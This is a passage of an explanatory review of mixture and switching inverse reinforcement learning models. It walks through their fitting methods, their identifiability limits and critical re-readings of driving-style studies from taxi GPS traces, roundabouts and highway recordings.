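# What mixture and switching reward models have recovered from real human and animal behaviour

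## How several reward functions are fitted to one record of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of statistical methods that infer what an agent was pursuing from a record of its behaviour. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation, and sometimes each action, a number for how much the agent wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a reward function and finding behaviour that collects a lot of reward. The early uses of IRL listed in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) include a helicopter that learned aerobatics from an expert pilot and software that predicted taxi routes.

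Most IRL methods assume that a single reward function explains the whole record. This assumption is poor when the record pools many people who want different things, or when a thirsty animal drinks its fill and then goes home. Mixture reward models let each recorded sequence come from one of several reward functions. Switching reward models also let the reward function change partway through a sequence. Researchers have fitted one or the other to drivers, Twitter users, dam operators, players of economic games, pedestrians, intensive-care clinicians and mice. In every case, it is unclear whether the recovered reward functions describe those people and animals or mostly reflect how the modellers divided the data and set up the fit.

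### From a reward to the probability of an action

A driver crosses the same city several times a week. The state is the driver's location, such as a junction, and the action is the turn the driver makes there. A trajectory is one trip written as a sequence of states and actions. The states, the actions and the probability of reaching each next state from the present state and action form a Markov decision process, the standard frame for IRL. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the basic models, the driver's choice also depends only on the present state, so if fuel matters to the driver, the modeller has to include the fuel level in the state.

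The reward function scores each turn. It is often a weighted sum of features, such as minutes spent and tolls paid, each with a negative weight, so learning the reward means learning the weights. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ as much as one now. A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value with γ = 0.9 and 90% with γ = 0.99. Modellers usually pick γ by hand. If they pick a low γ, a distant destination hardly counts, and the same trip has to be explained by nearer rewards.

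A turn can be unpleasant in itself and still lead somewhere good. The quantity that takes both into account is Q(s,a), the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) computes V(s′) as the Q of the best next action, while other papers use a smoothed version of the maximum.

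A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Nearly all the models in this literature use a softmax policy, also called a Boltzmann policy:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,b))

Here the sum runs over all available actions b. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in Q. With β = 1 and two roads to choose from, the driver takes the motorway with probability 0.8 if its Q is 1.39 higher than the other road's, and with probability 0.5 if the two are equal. The parameter β controls how consistently the driver follows Q, and at β = 0 all actions are equally likely. The model allows for mistakes but assumes that those with a larger loss in Q are rarer. A driver who misses the exit out of habit does not fit that pattern, and the fitted reward will represent the habit as a preference.

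### One reward function per trip

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, point out that taxi drivers going between the same two places may take quite different routes, depending on whether the passenger wants to save time or money. Nobody labels the trips. The mixture model therefore treats the label as missing data. It has K reward classes, each with its own reward function and policy, and a share ρₖ of trips that come from class k. The probability of one trip is

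p(trip) = Σₖ ρₖ Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, k)

that is, the product of the action probabilities under each class, averaged over the classes. (The transition probabilities are the same in every class, so they drop out of the comparison.) Multiplying over all trips gives the likelihood of the record.

Suppose a driver who wants to save time takes the motorway with probability 0.8 at each junction, and one who wants to save money takes it with probability 0.3. On one trip, the driver takes the motorway twice and then a side road. The first type of driver would make this trip with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the second with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. If the two types are equally common, the probability that the driver is of the first type is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.063) = 0.67.

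That calculation is half of expectation-maximisation (EM), the usual fitting method. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) applied EM to this problem in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. The E step computes the probability that each trip belongs to each class. The M step sets each ρₖ to the average probability for class k, then runs ordinary IRL once per class, weighting each trip by its probability of belonging to that class. The two steps alternate until the estimates barely change.

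Suppose a second trip goes side road, side road, motorway. Its likelihood is 0.032 under the time class and 0.147 under the cost class, so it belongs to the time class with probability 0.18. The M step now sets the share of the time class to (0.67 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.42. If all junctions are alike, refitting a class means finding the reward that reproduces its weighted share of motorway choices. That share is 0.60 for the time class and 0.43 for the cost class, compared with starting guesses of 0.8 and 0.3. Another round gives 0.53 and 0.48. The classes are merging, as they should, because a single driver who takes the motorway with probability 0.5 at every junction makes these two trips more probable than any pair of distinct drivers could. The 0.67 in the first round was calculated correctly, but on the assumption that the two kinds of driver existed.

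Assignments quickly become more certain as trips get longer. If the pattern motorway, motorway, side road repeats ten times, the odds in favour of the first class grow from about 2 to 1 to about 1,200 to 1. Near-certain assignments are therefore normal in long recordings, and they only mean that one class fits better than the other, though both may fit badly.

### A reward function that changes on the way

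A driver might hurry until the children are at school and economise afterwards. In a switching model the active class is a hidden variable zₜ that can change at each step. Zhu and colleagues let it follow a Markov chain: the first class comes from a starting distribution ρ, and after that Λ(i,j) is the probability of moving from class i to class j. For one particular sequence of classes, the joint probability of the classes and the actions is

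ρ(z₁) π(a₁ | s₁, z₁) × Πₜ Λ(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ)

with the product running from the second step to the last. The likelihood of the trajectory is the sum of this over every possible sequence of classes. If the chain can never leave the class it starts in, the formula collapses to the mixture model.

With K classes and n steps there are Kⁿ sequences, too many to list for a long recording. The forward-backward algorithm computes the sum over them in about nK² operations. For each step and class, a forward pass computes the probability of the behaviour up to that step, and a backward pass computes the probability of the behaviour after it. Multiplying the two and normalising over classes gives the probability that the class was active at that step. For the trip above, suppose the driver keeps the same class from one junction to the next with probability 0.9. The time class then has probability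 0.73 at the first junction, 0.69 at the second and 0.50 at the third. The switching model allows for the possibility that the driver had changed class by the final side road, whereas the mixture model assumes one class for the whole trip.

Computing these step-by-step probabilities is the E step. In the M step, the starting distribution becomes the average of the first-step probabilities, and Λ(i,j) becomes the expected number of moves from i to j divided by the expected number of non-final steps spent in i. IRL then fits each reward function separately, weighting each step by the probability that the function's class was active. Zhu and colleagues do this weighting by random sampling, adding each step to a class's data with that probability, which makes each round of the fit partly random.

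Later models change the rule for switching. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the switching probabilities depend on where the animal is and the rewards depend on recently visited states. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the Markov chain with a small neural network that takes the trajectory so far as input. Both models keep the general form of the E step and the weighted refitting.

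### How many classes

EM requires the number of classes, K, to be set in advance. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues supply it themselves. Zhu and colleagues defend this requirement as an advantage, since it lets researchers choose how finely to divide behaviour according to their expertise and interest. That is reasonable for description, but it means the analysis cannot also establish how many classes there are.

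Alternatively, modellers can use the data to choose K, the number of classes. They keep some trajectories out of the fitting, compute how probable the fitted model makes them (the held-out log-likelihood), and pick the K with the highest score. The score should fall once extra classes start fitting noise, but it may keep rising. Sheng and colleagues fitted their model to mice in a maze with one to six classes and got held-out scores of −0.871, −0.760, −0.646, −0.587, −0.546 and −0.521. They settled on three classes because the task had two obvious events, drinking and going home, because they judged that the gains levelled off from four, and because an earlier paper had used three. They also warn that too large a K breaks trajectories into segments nobody can interpret. I think an extra class can raise the score by capturing anything that makes the next action more predictable, whether or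 not it reflects a goal, as in any flexible model of behaviour.

A common compromise is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for every extra parameter, but it does not always settle the number of classes. For a task in which mice chose between two water spouts, Zhu and colleagues found both two and three classes reasonable by this criterion, and used three for "biological interpretability".

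Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, infer the number of classes, K, instead of fixing it, by putting a Dirichlet process prior on the classes. Under this prior, a trip joins an existing class with a weight equal to the number of other trips already in it, and opens a new class with weight α. If seven other trips are in the time class and three in the cost class, and α = 1, the prior probabilities are 7/11 for the time class, 3/11 for the cost class and 1/11 for a new class. The algorithm proposes a class by this rule, draws a fresh reward function if the class is new, and accepts or rejects the move according to how well the old and the proposed reward explain the trip. Repeating this many times produces a distribution over groupings, including over the number of classes. The modeller still chooses α and the prior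 over rewards, and both affect how readily new classes appear.

On a simulated highway with three kinds of driver, Choi and Kim's method found 3.1 to 3.3 classes on average. EM found 2.2 when allowed three classes and 3.1 when allowed six. Switching models are harder for this kind of prior because, as Zhu and colleagues note, a plain Dirichlet process does not model a state's persistence over time, and tends to create redundant classes and switch rapidly between them.

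### Different starts, different answers

EM can miss a class even when given the right number of classes. No round lowers the likelihood, but EM stops once its steps no longer raise it, and the solution it has reached may not be the best one overall. For example, if two classes start out identical, every trip fits both equally well. The M step then refits both to the same data, so they stay identical however different the drivers are.

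Fitting can also get stuck in more realistic cases, when people differ in more than one way. Drivers might vary in whether they avoid tolls and, independently, in whether they avoid left turns. With K = 2, one starting point may lead to a split by tolls and another to a split by turns. Both splits describe the drivers reasonably well, and their likelihoods could be close.

Snoswell and colleagues simulated agents with three different goals crossing a grid, repeated this a hundred times, and fitted mixtures by EM, starting either at random or from a preliminary clustering of the trajectories. The held-out negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was almost the same, 20.05 for random starts and 19.65 for clustered ones. The error in sorting trajectories by goal, where 0 is perfect, was 0.13 for random starts and 0.03 for clustered ones. So two fits can predict behaviour about equally well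 and still assign different goals to the same trajectories. Real drivers and mice come without true goal labels, so only the held-out likelihood can be computed for them.

The usual remedy is to run EM many times and keep the best result. Zhu and colleagues used ten random starts and kept the fit with the highest log-likelihood on the test set. This makes a bad fit less likely, but they used the same trajectories to select the fit and to evaluate it, so the reported scores are probably a little too high. They also published only the best fit, so readers can't see how different the other nine were.

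### Many reward functions behind one policy

Even a perfect fit leaves the reward function partly open. Arora and Doshi give the extreme case: a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any record. The softmax policy rules that one out unless the agent acts at random, but plenty of others remain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved exactly which. Take any policy π, choose any number v(s) for each state, and define

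r(s,a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) v(s′)

An agent with this reward follows exactly the policy π when β = 1 and V is the smoothed version, whatever the values of v(s).

Suppose a driver moves between the city edge and a village. The motorway always leads to the city edge, the side road always leads to the village, and in both places the driver takes the motorway with probability 0.8. Let γ = 0.9. Reward A in the table sets v to zero in both places, and reward B sets v to 2 in the village.

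| Driver is at | Road taken | Probability | Reward A | Reward B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City edge | Motorway | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| City edge | Side road | 0.2 | −1.61 | −3.41 |
| Village | Motorway | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.78 |
| Village | Side road | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.41 |

Under reward A, the driver likes motorways and does not care about places. Under reward B, the driver seems desperate to leave the village. Both rewards produce the same behaviour, because B adds 2 for each step that starts in the village and subtracts 1.8, which is 2 discounted by one step, for each step that leads there.

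This kind of change is called potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces. It shows that, with a fixed starting distribution and fixed transitions, behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and differences on events that have probability zero. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential shaping combined with multiplying the reward by a positive number corresponds exactly to rescaling and shifting the total reward of whole trajectories. These changes preserve the ranking of trajectories from a given start, but not the reward for a single turn. Doubling every reward and halving β also gives the same policy, so behaviour alone can't separate the overall scale of the reward from β.

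With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. The policy fixes n(k − 1) of them, which leaves one free number per state. In a maze with 127 locations and four actions, that is 127 free numbers out of 508 for each class. Cao and colleagues also show that the reward becomes identifiable up to a constant if behaviour under it is observed with two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Records of real behaviour seldom include such variation. Modellers more often narrow the family of reward functions that fit the same policy by assumption, for instance by letting reward depend only on location or on a few chosen features, and any error in the assumption carries over to the recovered reward. A reward map, meaning a reward function drawn over places, is one member of such a family, so when comparing two fits, comparing both the policies and the maps is safer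 than comparing the maps alone.

### Three tests for a reward class

A reward class is *stable* if it reappears when the model is refitted with new random seeds, different settings and different preprocessing. Settings include the number of classes K, the discount factor and any penalty on frequent switching. Preprocessing is everything the modellers do to the raw record before fitting, such as selecting, cutting or merging trajectories, dividing space into states and choosing features. Because the numbering of classes is arbitrary, a fair check requires matching the classes from the two fits before comparing their policies and the behaviour assigned to each.

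A fitted reward function is *interpretable* if researchers name it by a criterion they set before fitting. For the drivers, they could require that a "time" class accept tolls to save minutes and account for most airport trips. Names chosen after seeing the result are much weaker evidence, because almost every reward map has a high point somewhere and people are good at inventing explanations for it.

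A class is *replicable* if it reappears in new data, such as data from other drivers, another city or another group of mice. The strict test is to fit the model from scratch to the new data and check whether the same class appears. A weaker test is to apply the original classes to the new data and check whether they still predict behaviour. Held-out log-likelihood is usually neither test, because the held-out trajectories tend to come from the same individuals and the same preprocessing as the training data. A class can be stable and still fail to replicate if it reflects a quirk of one dataset that turns up in every fit to it.

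## Driving styles from GPS records and traffic recordings

Driving is a natural place to look for reward classes because records are plentiful and most people already believe that drivers come in types, such as cautious and aggressive. Researchers have looked for types in a driving simulator, taxi GPS traces, and recordings of roundabouts and highways. Some of these studies fit several reward functions together and group trips by how well each function explains them. Others first cluster the trips by a few measurements and then fit a reward function to each cluster, so the choice of measurements largely determines the classes.

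### One person acting four drivers

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, who introduced the EM mixture, tried it on a human driver in a simple simulator. The car moved at a constant speed along a three-lane highway with off-road strips on both sides, and the driver could steer left, steer right or stay in lane. One person drove in four prescribed styles, for between ten seconds and two minutes. The styles were "Safe" (avoid collisions and stay on the road), "Student" (avoid collisions, but could leave the road), "Demolition" (hit every car and stay on the road) and "Nasty" (hit every car, and could leave the road).

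The reward was a weighted sum of speed, collisions, off-road visits and the negatives of all three. At constant speed, presumably only collisions and off-road visits could distinguish one steering choice from another. The four styles are the four combinations of attitudes to these two events, so the features suited the styles about as well as possible.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fitted six classes to the four driving styles. They then took a new stretch of Student driving, computed the probability of each class given that stretch, and averaged the six reward functions using those probabilities as weights. The resulting policy scored higher on Student's own reward function than a policy learned from the new stretch alone or one learned from all the recordings combined.

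So the mixture helped to imitate a style that the experimenters had prescribed. The paper gives results only for the Student style and does not describe the six classes, so readers cannot tell whether the four styles were recovered as four separate classes. It examines surplus classes only in a separate test with simulated travellers on a small grid with puddles, where five classes fitted to two kinds of traveller gave two distinct policies and three copies. Those copies are harmless because they are easy to recognise. Real drivers follow no script, so surplus classes fitted to their data may look meaningful.

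### Singapore taxis that switch on the way

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, let the reward change within a trip. They used GPS traces from 59 taxis of the Comfort company in Singapore, all with the same origin and destination, matched to a network of 193 road segments. The reward for a segment depends on its shortest-path distance to the destination and on six features that indicate which of six named roads it belongs to.

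With two classes, the probability of switching depends on the taxi's speed v through a logistic curve:

P(class 1 next | class i now) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵢv + bᵢ)))

The fit estimates a slope aᵢ and an offset bᵢ for each current class. Speed affects only the switching, not the reward, because the three researchers argue that drivers find out how fast traffic is moving on a road only when they get there, so they cannot use speed to plan.

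Nguyen and colleagues named the two recovered rewards "direct" and "detour", after the drivers' intentions. The direct reward has a weight of −49 on distance from the destination and 35.7 on Jalan Bukit Merah, the road that the shortest route uses. The detour reward has weights of 30.5 on Depot Road and 23.7 on Jalan Bukit Merah. Drivers in the direct class hardly ever left it, whatever their speed. Those in the detour class tended to stay in it when traffic was slow and leave it when traffic was fast. A mixture model without switching, fitted to the same trips, produced two versions of the direct reward and no detour class.

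The class names seem less apt when one follows a single trip. In the example that Nguyen and colleagues map, the taxi starts in the detour class on the slip road leaving the expressway, switches to the direct class as it turns towards Depot Road, and stays in that class along Depot Road, Henderson Road and Jalan Bukit Merah. The driver therefore makes the actual detour under the reward named for driving directly. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the switch to speed, since the slip road climbs and taxis are slow on it. A simpler reading is that the two classes separate slow stretches of road from fast ones, and that the intentions are an interpretation added afterwards.

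The checks do not settle this. The switching model gave the trips a higher average log-likelihood than the mixture, but the average covers all 59 trips, including those used for fitting. The switching model contains the mixture as a special case, so it should fit the training trips at least as well. Nguyen and colleagues chose two classes because a third was similar to one of the others, and they kept the best of 20 random starts without describing the other 19.

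NIPS, which accepted the paper, published the reviews and the reply. One reviewer thought the simulated experiments used too few features to test a single reward function fairly. The reply conceded that in some cases more features would let one reward function explain the behaviour. I would give this concession more weight than it gets in the paper. If adding the gradient of the road or the position of traffic lights could remove a class, then that class partly reflects the features the modellers left out.

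### Clustering Porto's taxi trips before EM

Snoswell and colleagues start EM from a clustering of the trips to keep it away from poor solutions. They turn each trip into a list of numbers by adding up the features of its road segments, giving later segments less weight. K-means clustering then sorts these lists into K groups by similarity. Ordinary IRL fits one reward function to each group, or, in a version that needs less computation, the group's average features serve directly as its reward weights. EM then starts from these reward functions and may reassign the trips.

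They also prove a guarantee for the version that takes less computation. Suppose k-means has put every trip in the right group, and each trip is at least m times as probable under its own group's reward as under any other, after allowing for the sizes of the groups. The first E step then assigns each trip to its own group with probability at least m/(m + K − 1), where K is the number of groups. With three groups and m = 18, that probability is at least 0.9. The better separated the groups are in feature space, the larger m becomes and the less EM changes the assignments.

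This guarantees that EM will stay close to the clustering, but it does not show that the groups correspond to what drivers want. The guarantee also requires the groups to be mostly distinct, and Snoswell and colleagues say the Porto taxi data "substantially violated" that condition.

The Porto record covers taxi trips from 2013–14 on a network of 292,604 road segments. The 24 features describe the type of road, the number of lanes and the region of the city, each multiplied by the segment's length. Added up over a trip, they show roughly how many kilometres the taxi drove on highways, on single-lane streets or in the northern suburbs. The number of classes, three, came from clustering these totals with a separate method that estimates the number of groups, not from the reward model. Snoswell and colleagues repeated the fit eight times, each time with 1,000 random trips for fitting and 8,000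 for testing.

They describe the resulting styles but do not name them. They report that about 85–90% of drivers prefer higher speed limits, and that most prefer routes through the northern and western suburbs, perhaps because a ring road runs there. The remaining reward functions favour the eastern suburbs, or roads other than highways. The percentages must refer to trips, not drivers, since the model assigns each trip separately. Speed limits are not among the listed features, so that preference is presumably an interpretation of the weights on road type.

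None of these styles corresponds to either of the passengers who motivated the study, one in a hurry and the other saving money. Neither preference could have appeared directly, because the features include no fare or travel time. The regional preferences also have an ordinary explanation that Snoswell and colleagues do not discuss, which is that a taxi whose passenger lives in the east will drive there.

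The Porto results give better evidence about stability than the Singapore results. Snoswell and colleagues found that the learned rewards were largely similar, with a few exceptions, whether EM started from a clustering or at random, so k-means alone is less likely to have produced the classes. However, they compared plots of the best fit from each method, although they could also have applied their numerical measure of agreement between two groupings to the Porto assignments. The held-out negative log-likelihoods, between 304.0 and 305.6 per trip, differ by less than their margins of error. The comparison includes no single-reward model, so it does not show whether three classes predict the taxis' behaviour any better than one.

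EM stopped after an average of 1.17 rounds when it started from the k-means clusters with fitted rewards, compared with 3.33 from random starts. This saved about two hours of computing per fit. It also means that EM barely changed the k-means groups.

The warning about poor local solutions comes entirely from the simulated grid in the previous section. Random and clustered starts sorted the trajectories differently there and recovered different rewards, despite similar held-out scores. Snoswell and colleagues matched the learned rewards with the true ones and measured how much value an agent would lose by following the learned ones. The loss was 6.75 from random starts and 3.70 from clustered starts.

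They then varied the settings, with at least 20 repeats of each. More overlap between the goals made every method worse, though k-means starts generally still did best. A softer clustering method, which splits trips between groups, did badly when some goals were rare. With three true goals and one to five classes, the errors in sorting and in reward reached their minimum or stopped falling at three, but the likelihood did not identify three as the right number. The Porto groups overlap heavily, so the simulations suggest that EM is less trustworthy there than on the cleaner grids.

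### Three styles or a continuum

Drivers may not fall into distinct types. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) set out to learn a distribution of cost functions, where a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. They used 270 trajectories from two roundabouts, one in Germany and one in the United States, and selected drivers who had little interaction with other traffic. Each cost is a weighted sum of three quantities: the squared difference between actual and desired speed, squared acceleration, and squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The desired speed is an assumption, which the researchers calculated from the curve of the road and an acceleration of 1.8 m/s² that they set by hand.

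One version of their method still uses classes. It sorts the trajectories into three clusters by these same three quantities, then learns one cost function per cluster without reassigning any trajectories. A new driver gets the cost function of the most probable cluster.

The other version treats driving style as a continuum. It learns a separate cost function for every recorded trajectory, finds the k recorded trajectories most similar to a new driver's, and combines their cost functions, giving closer matches more weight.

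On the 60 test trajectories, a single cost function missed the driver's actual position by 9.91 metres on average. The error fell to 8.67 metres with three clusters and 6.46 metres with the continuum. If drivers came in three types, three cost functions should have done nearly as well as the continuum. The gap is moderate evidence against three types, but weaker evidence against types in general, because Sun and colleagues give no real-data results for more clusters. They also report the continuum with k = 19 because that value worked best, and they describe no separate data for choosing it. On simulated data, the error was smallest with k = 1 and grew with k. They attribute the difference to noise and sparse data, which is plausible because each cost function comes from a single drive.

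Unusually, Sun and colleagues asked people whether the styles made sense. Ten students with a technical background in autonomous driving each watched 60 videos and chose "track desired velocity", "minimize acceleration" or "no preference" to describe the driver's preference. Sun and colleagues report that the answers matched the clusters well. They show the agreement in a bar chart but give no percentage in the text and no measure of how much the students agreed with one another.

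The videos in this first study showed driving simulated from the learned cost functions. A participant who recognised "minimize acceleration" was recognising the behaviour of a cost function that penalises acceleration, which tells us little about the real driver. A second study tested the match to real driving more directly. The same ten people saw a real drive next to two simulated ones and judged which simulation imitated it better. Sun and colleagues report, again with bar charts, that the answers favoured their methods over a single cost function. This suggests that drivers vary, but it doesn't support any particular division into styles.

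In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) fitted a separate reward function to each driver in recordings of US Highway 101, without grouping the drivers. These personal rewards predicted held-out segments better than one shared reward did. But each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers cut that time into 50 five-second segments, so the segments must overlap, with neighbours sharing about four seconds. They fitted each reward to 35 segments chosen at random and tested it on the other 15, so most of the test driving was also in the training data.

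Huang and colleagues' preprocessing also affected the reward features. Their method compares each real drive with smooth candidate paths generated from polynomials. Human driving is too jerky to match any of these candidates, so they replaced the human paths with polynomials too. The learned weights on acceleration and jerk therefore describe the smoothed paths, which may differ from what the drivers did.

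### Sorting vehicles by risk before fitting

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *HAD-Gen*, wanted varied simulated traffic for testing autonomous vehicles, and took their styles from drone recordings of a highway in the Automatum dataset. They sorted the vehicles before fitting any reward, using two measures of danger:

time headway = gap to the car in front / own speed

inverse time-to-collision = closing speed / gap

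Thresholds from earlier work classify these as low, medium or high risk at each moment. K-means then sorts the vehicles into three groups by the share of time each vehicle spent at each risk level. The number of groups and their names, "cautious", "normal" and "aggressive", follow an earlier survey of driving styles. The method classified 2,297 vehicles as cautious, 7,776 as normal and 7 as aggressive.

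These classes are therefore inputs to the reward model, which cannot move a vehicle to another class even if that class's reward explains the vehicle's driving better. Wang and colleagues also include headway among the ten reward features, so some contrast in the headway weights is built in.

The reward model adds a set of weights for each class. Wang and colleagues take the large weights on lateral acceleration and distance from the lane centre as signs that aggressive drivers change lanes abruptly and stray from the middle of the lane, and the negative headway weight as a sign that they accept more risk.

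But almost all the weights are larger for the aggressive class, and their overall size does not reflect a preference, as explained in the previous section. Dividing each class's ten weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 17.5 for the aggressive class and 6.6 for each of the others, removes the difference in scale. The table shows the weights for five of the ten features before and after this division.

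| Feature | Cautious | Normal | Aggressive | Cautious, rescaled | Normal, rescaled | Aggressive, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | −2.86 | −1.36 | −4.41 | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Lateral acceleration | 2.90 | 4.49 | 10.10 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Longitudinal jerk | −2.82 | −3.28 | 6.19 | −0.42 | −0.50 | 0.35 |
| Headway to the car in front | 0.17 | −0.52 | −1.30 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
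| Distance from lane centre | 1.98 | 1.38 | 7.46 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Two of the published interpretations no longer hold after rescaling. Lateral acceleration has more weight in the normal class than in the aggressive one, and the headway weight is practically the same in both. The contrasts in jerk and lane position remain. Rescaling also removes an odd result in the original numbers, in which aggressive drivers seem to dislike speed more than all other drivers do.

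Another oddity remains, which is that all three classes have a positive weight on lateral acceleration, implying that even cautious drivers prefer more of it. Wang and colleagues compare real drives with smooth polynomial paths of the kind that Huang and colleagues used, and do not mention smoothing the real drives to match. Real steering contains more small sideways movements than a polynomial path does, so the positive weight could come from that difference rather than from the drivers' preferences.

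Seven vehicles provide very little data for estimating ten weights. Wang and colleagues report no refits with other random seeds. They used 13 recordings from a single map, 11 for training and 2 for testing, and leave other road layouts to future work.

The simulated drivers behave as their names suggest. In the test recordings, the final aggressive policy had a collision rate of 13.6%, the normal one 6.9% and the cautious one 3.2%. But Wang and colleagues also trained baseline policies to copy recorded actions, without a reward function, and these had collision rates in the same order, at 15.4%, 11.2% and 8.8%. Sorting the vehicles by risk seems to be enough to produce this order.

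One can also learn the rewards first and then cluster the drivers by them. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, did this with 42 drivers from Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose cars had recorded them following other vehicles. They divided speed and following distance into five intervals each and learned each driver's reward for each of the 25 combinations. They then ran k-means on these rewards and chose four groups, because adding more tightened the groups only slightly.

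The first group prefers high speed and a short distance, which the paper calls a confident style. Two groups prefer medium speeds but differ in the distance they prefer. The fourth prefers low speed and a short distance, which the paper notes is how people usually drive in heavy traffic. That group may be people with a busy commute.

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues then predicted the groups of seven more drivers, using at most ten episodes of car-following from each. They compared each prediction with the group closest to a reward learned from the driver's remaining episodes. The best accuracy was 85.7%, or six drivers out of seven, and it was below 60% with fewer than six episodes. This check is useful because it tests whether a driver's group persists across separate episodes. However, the prediction used only the raw driving data. It probably succeeds because a reward over speeds and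 distances mostly describes the speeds and distances the driver kept to.

### Whether "aggressive" means the same thing twice

Among these studies, only Wang and colleagues call a fitted class "aggressive". The nearest equivalents in the simulator are Demolition and Nasty, which involve hitting other cars on purpose. Sun and colleagues mention aggressive drivers, meaning those who go first when merging, as an example, but they selected roundabout drivers with little interaction, so this style had almost no chance to appear. The taxi studies describe which roads drivers choose and have no features for how they drive along them.

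The closest match is between the aggressive drivers in *HAD-Gen* and the confident ones from Ann Arbor. Both rewards favour staying close to the car in front. They seem to differ on speed, which the confident drivers like and the aggressive ones do not, but this difference is hard to interpret. Headway is the gap divided by speed, so driving faster at the same gap shortens the headway, which the aggressive reward favours. The speed weight in that reward therefore describes only the effect of speed that remains after accounting for headway and eight other features. The Ann Arbor reward has no separate speed weight to compare it with.

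No named style carries the same reward weights in two of these studies, and the features differ too much for the weights to agree meaningfully. Even for similar features, weights with the same sign can have opposite meanings. Huang and colleagues measure risk by a quantity that rises as headway shrinks, so a negative weight there means keeping a distance, while a negative headway weight in *HAD-Gen* means closing the gap. A proper test would fit one set of features, on one scale, to both highway datasets and compare the rescaled weights of the matching classes. Both groups have published their code.

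## Highway drivers, Twitter users and dam operators

In *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021) applied one family of methods to records of ten people driving on a simulated highway, 14 Twitter accounts, and 65 years of water releases from Lake Como in northern Italy. They grouped the drivers and the Twitter users by reward, and divided the water-release record into periods with different rewards.

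### Weights that make the gradient vanish

Many IRL methods compute Q for every candidate reward, so they need a model of how likely each action is to lead to each next state, which nobody has for Twitter. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) introduced Σ-GIRL, which needs only recordings of behaviour. It relies on the fact that if a driver already collects as much reward as possible, slightly changing their behaviour will not collect more.

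The method first fits a policy to each person's recorded actions, without using a reward function. The policy is a formula or a small neural network with adjustable parameters, one of which might control how readily a driver overtakes.

It then estimates how the expected total of each reward feature would change if a parameter θ rose slightly. The estimate is the average over trajectories of

Σₜ gₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

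where φ is the feature. The factor gₜ adds up, over all steps until t, how much a small rise in θ would raise the log probability of the action the driver took. Suppose the road ahead tends to be clearer on trips where the driver overtakes more than usual. The estimate will then be that overtaking more would raise the open-road feature.

The last step finds feature weights for which these changes cancel. If overtaking slightly more would raise the open-road feature by 3 and lower the keep-right feature by 1, a driver who is content with the present amount of overtaking must weight keep-right three times as heavily as open road. Σ-GIRL requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so the weight is 0.75 for keep-right and 0.25 for open road.

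Each policy parameter gives one such equation. Moving back to the right sooner might raise keep-right by 2 and lower open road by 6, which the same weights satisfy. But if the estimate from a few short drives is 5 instead of 6, no pair of weights satisfies both equations. Σ-GIRL therefore treats the estimates as noisy. Let G be the table of estimated changes, with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature, and let w be the weights. The method minimises

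(Gw)ᵀ C(w)⁻¹ (Gw)

where C(w) is the estimated covariance of Gw, so noisier equations count for less.

Ramponi and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the estimated and the true weights is at most

√(16 d q ‖Σ‖ / (s² n))

for d policy parameters, q features and n trajectories. ‖Σ‖ is the size of the noise, and s is small when some other set of weights would almost make the changes cancel too. Halving this bound takes four times as many trajectories. The proof assumes that only one set of weights fits and that the covariance of the noise is known, but in practice it has to come from the same recordings. The drivers' policy network has 25 inputs, eight hidden units and three actions, which makes 235 parameters if every unit has a bias term. With three features, that is 705 estimated changes per driver, and each driver supplied only 50 trajectories. A standard correction makes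 such a covariance estimate usable, but the allowance for error must be rough.

The changes can also cancel when the weights are wrong. This happens if the behaviour is the worst possible under those weights, or if all the weight goes to a feature that the person cannot influence. Likmeta and colleagues warn against such features, and report that poorly designed rewards usually show up as all the weight falling on one feature.

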